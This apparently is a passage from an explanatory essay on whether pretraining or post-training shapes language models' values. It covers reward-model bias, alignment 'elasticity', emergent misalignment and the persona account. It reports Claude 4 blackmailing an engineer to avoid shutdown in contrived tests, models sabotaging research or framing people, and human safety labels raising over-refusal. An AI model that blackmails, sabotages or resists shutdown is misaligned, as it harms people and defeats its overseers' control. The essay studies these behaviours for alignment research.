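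The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the base models. Christian and colleagues also measured it with the idea behind DPO, that the log-ratio between two models' probabilities acts as a reward. The plain log-ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it:

score = ½·(p + q)·log(q / p)

If Gemma's probability for a word (p) is 10% and Llama's (q) is 40%, the score is their average, 0.25, times log 4, or about 0.35. For a junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million, the log-ratio is 6.9, but the score is only about 0.000003. On the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters.

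The researchers then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma chat models, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. On a larger dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after that many. Another group's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text.

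These experiments started from chat models, so Google's and Meta's own post-training could have contributed to the difference, although it was already present in the base models. The training adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which may have limited how much the reward models could change. Preference datasets contain few questions about the greatest thing ever, so the labels had little direct relevance to the test.

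If a developer builds the policy and the reward model on the same base model, the base model's bias can affect the assistant twice. Suppose the reference model is twice as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom", and the reward model has inherited a preference that scores "Love" 0.2 higher. If those are the only two answers and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "Love" by exp(2), or 7.4, which raises its share from 67% to 94%. This can happen even if no rater preferred "Love". The KL penalty can't correct the bias, because it pulls the policy towards the same base model.

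### Does tuning wear off?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models also tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts text well can be used to store it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and then trains on a little new data. Under certain assumptions about the data, they prove that

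loss of fit to the alignment data ≈ k × loss of fit to the pretraining data

up to a constant factor, where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. If there is a million times more pretraining data, the alignment data should lose its fit about a million times as fast. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, in which the weaker spring stretches further under the same pull.

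The theorem treats all the data as one pool, but developers train models in stages. In Tice's experiment, half a billion tokens of documents added at the end of base training had more effect than 5.5 billion spread throughout it. The amount of data alone therefore can't determine how firmly a model retains what it has learned.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model at successive points in SFT. They trained earlier versions on text written by later ones, and later versions on text written by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier versions' text gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. They interpret this as resistance to alignment, though the earlier versions' text may simply have been easier to predict.

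A second experiment tested how quickly models lose their tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their safety then declined faster before levelling off. The researchers found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

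The second round of training taught the opposite of the first, so the results don't show that all further training brings back the base model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues tested a milder case by fine-tuning their post-trained models on about 1.9 million conversations containing Python code and multiple-choice questions. The models' misalignment rates stayed close to their post-training levels. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own code may therefore weaken its earlier training less than the spring comparison suggests, though training it on harmful answers can quickly undo its caution.

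### Advice worked better than practice

In contrived tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026): safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training for other abilities had led to it, or it came from pretraining and safety training had not done enough to prevent it. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, but in the tests the model acted on its own with access to tools. The model may have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does.

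The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, in which it had the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional SFT data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
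| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of the right action helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for the action helped far more. In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model explained how to think about the choice. Only the user faced the dilemma in this data, but training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as many tokens in which the model itself faced dilemmas like those in the tests.

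The model trained on advice also generalized better, with the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broad automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A model trained on situations like those in a test can therefore score well on it and still misbehave elsewhere.

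To produce the final answers in the advice data, Claude rewrote each draft to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no additional data, so the subject of the advice wasn't enough on its own. When the researchers selected examples of the right action by their scores from the RLHF preference model, the results were worse than the 15% in the table. They think the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in this setting.

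Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well, before ordinary SFT. None of this text was about the test scenarios. Training on a large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Stories had little effect in Tice's experiments, where one set consisted of public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. Kutasov's stories described the AI's reasons and feelings, which may explain the difference, but the models trained on them were also more capable.

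These results show that better text can fix the behaviour, but they don't quite prove that pretraining caused it, because a fix can work without acting on the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues have two other pieces of evidence that it did. Reinforcement learning reduced misbehaviour, and Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. The second result suggests that safety training had become partly attached to the name "Claude". Google DeepMind, however, traced much of the blackmail in Gemini to the answers used for SFT.

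### One character among many

The persona account offers an explanation for the effect of the name, and for why advice might change what a model does when it is the one under threat. According to Marks and colleagues, a base model has learned to predict many kinds of character, and post-training narrows down which of them the Assistant is. Each training example acts as evidence:

P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | prompt, character)

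This resembles the interpretation of RLHF as Bayes' rule, but the probabilities are assigned to characters instead of answers. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability on a conscientious character and 1% on a malicious one. Developers then train it on an answer that hides a security flaw in a user's program. The conscientious character would write such an answer 0.1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, this one example raises the malicious character's probability to 83%. Real training changes the probabilities much less per example, but in the same direction.

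That would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts saying it wants to harm people. It also explains why openly asking for insecure code in the training prompts prevented broad misalignment. Both characters would write the code if the user asked for it, so the examples give little evidence about which one the Assistant is. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told that it was Pangolin, the model replied in German, although no training example had shown it doing so. Documents about Claude's constitution could work the same way.

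Features inside the networks also provide some evidence that post-training does not build the Assistant from scratch. Many of the features that represent sarcasm or secrecy in human characters affect the Assistant's behaviour too.

Several kinds of finding would count against the account:

- **Behaviour unlike any character's.** Marks and colleagues accept this as contrary evidence. One example may be the model in Geng and colleagues' DPO experiment that turned nearly every word into a heading. It is hard to think of a person or fictional robot who writes like that.
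- **Traits that don't depend on pretraining.** If models pretrained without a certain kind of character still acquired its traits from the same post-training, selection would be a poor explanation. Tice's results are mixed on this point, because good-AI documents had a lasting effect but much of the benefit of removing AI text disappeared.
- **Goals outside the character.** A network might play the Assistant only when that served some other aim. Marks and colleagues leave this possibility open, and it may become more likely as developers use more reinforcement learning.
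- **Training that changes only narrow contexts.** If post-training selects a whole character, good behaviour learned in one setting should appear in others.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also co-wrote the persona account, and the two positions are compatible if a model can learn what Claude is like without always acting as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues found such a gap even in Claude Opus 4.5, which answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

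But that reply also makes the account harder to test. Broad generalization could be explained as a change in the character, and narrow generalization as the model playing a different character. Because the pretraining text contains so many characters, almost any result can be made to fit afterwards. The account is more useful when it predicts a result, as it might have done for prompts that ask for insecure code.

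### Pretraining and post-training compared

| | Pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 550 billion tokens in Tice's models, and trillions in large ones | About 4 billion tokens of SFT in Tice's models, then preference pairs |
| Kind of signal | Text to predict, with no label for good or bad conduct | Example answers, comparisons and rewards for the assistant's own replies |
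| Breadth of effect | Reaches situations that post-training missed, but added documents had little effect on general personality | Broad for format and manner; for conduct, it depends on whether the data gives reasons |
| Persistence | Much of the effect of good-AI documents survived SFT and DPO | Survived harmless fine-tuning, but a few hundred harmful examples can weaken it |
| Ease of correction | A new 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20,000 GPU-hours | A DPO run on that model takes about 30 GPU-hours |

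The first row exaggerates the difference. Most pretraining text has nothing to do with how an AI should behave, and the good-AI documents totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, not much more than the SFT data. Pretraining is also easier to correct than the last row implies, because a developer can add documents at the end. After post-training, the model that received good-AI documents only in its last billion tokens was within two or three points of the model that received them throughout.

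The argument that pretraining is the main source of a model's values rests partly on these documents, which changed the base model's score on the matched questions by 35.5 points, while all of post-training changed the ordinary model's score by about 10. Pretraining also gives the reward model its starting point, so it influences how the reward model scores answers during post-training. Labels can't cover every situation, and Anthropic's experience with blackmail suggests that where they don't, a model often falls back on what it learned from pretraining text.

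However, a base model has no settled values to pass on, and one set of answers becomes the default only after post-training. The labels can make a large difference. In OpenAI's experiment with rule-based rewards, for example, human safety labels sharply increased over-refusal. Post-training also cut the misalignment rate of Tice's worst base model from 73.5% to 45.7%, even though none of the data targeted misalignment. With enough preference pairs, even the gap between love and freedom mostly closed for Llama and Gemma.

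Post-training therefore has more influence on behaviour that developers label heavily, such as refusals and the format of answers, while pretraining has more influence where labels are scarce. The exact split depends on how much a researcher changes each stage, so a single figure would mean little. Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining text and used one post-training recipe, while OpenAI compared different safety training on similar models. If Tice and colleagues had used a post-training recipe with a hundred thousand preference pairs about AI that deceives its developers, most of the difference they found might have disappeared.
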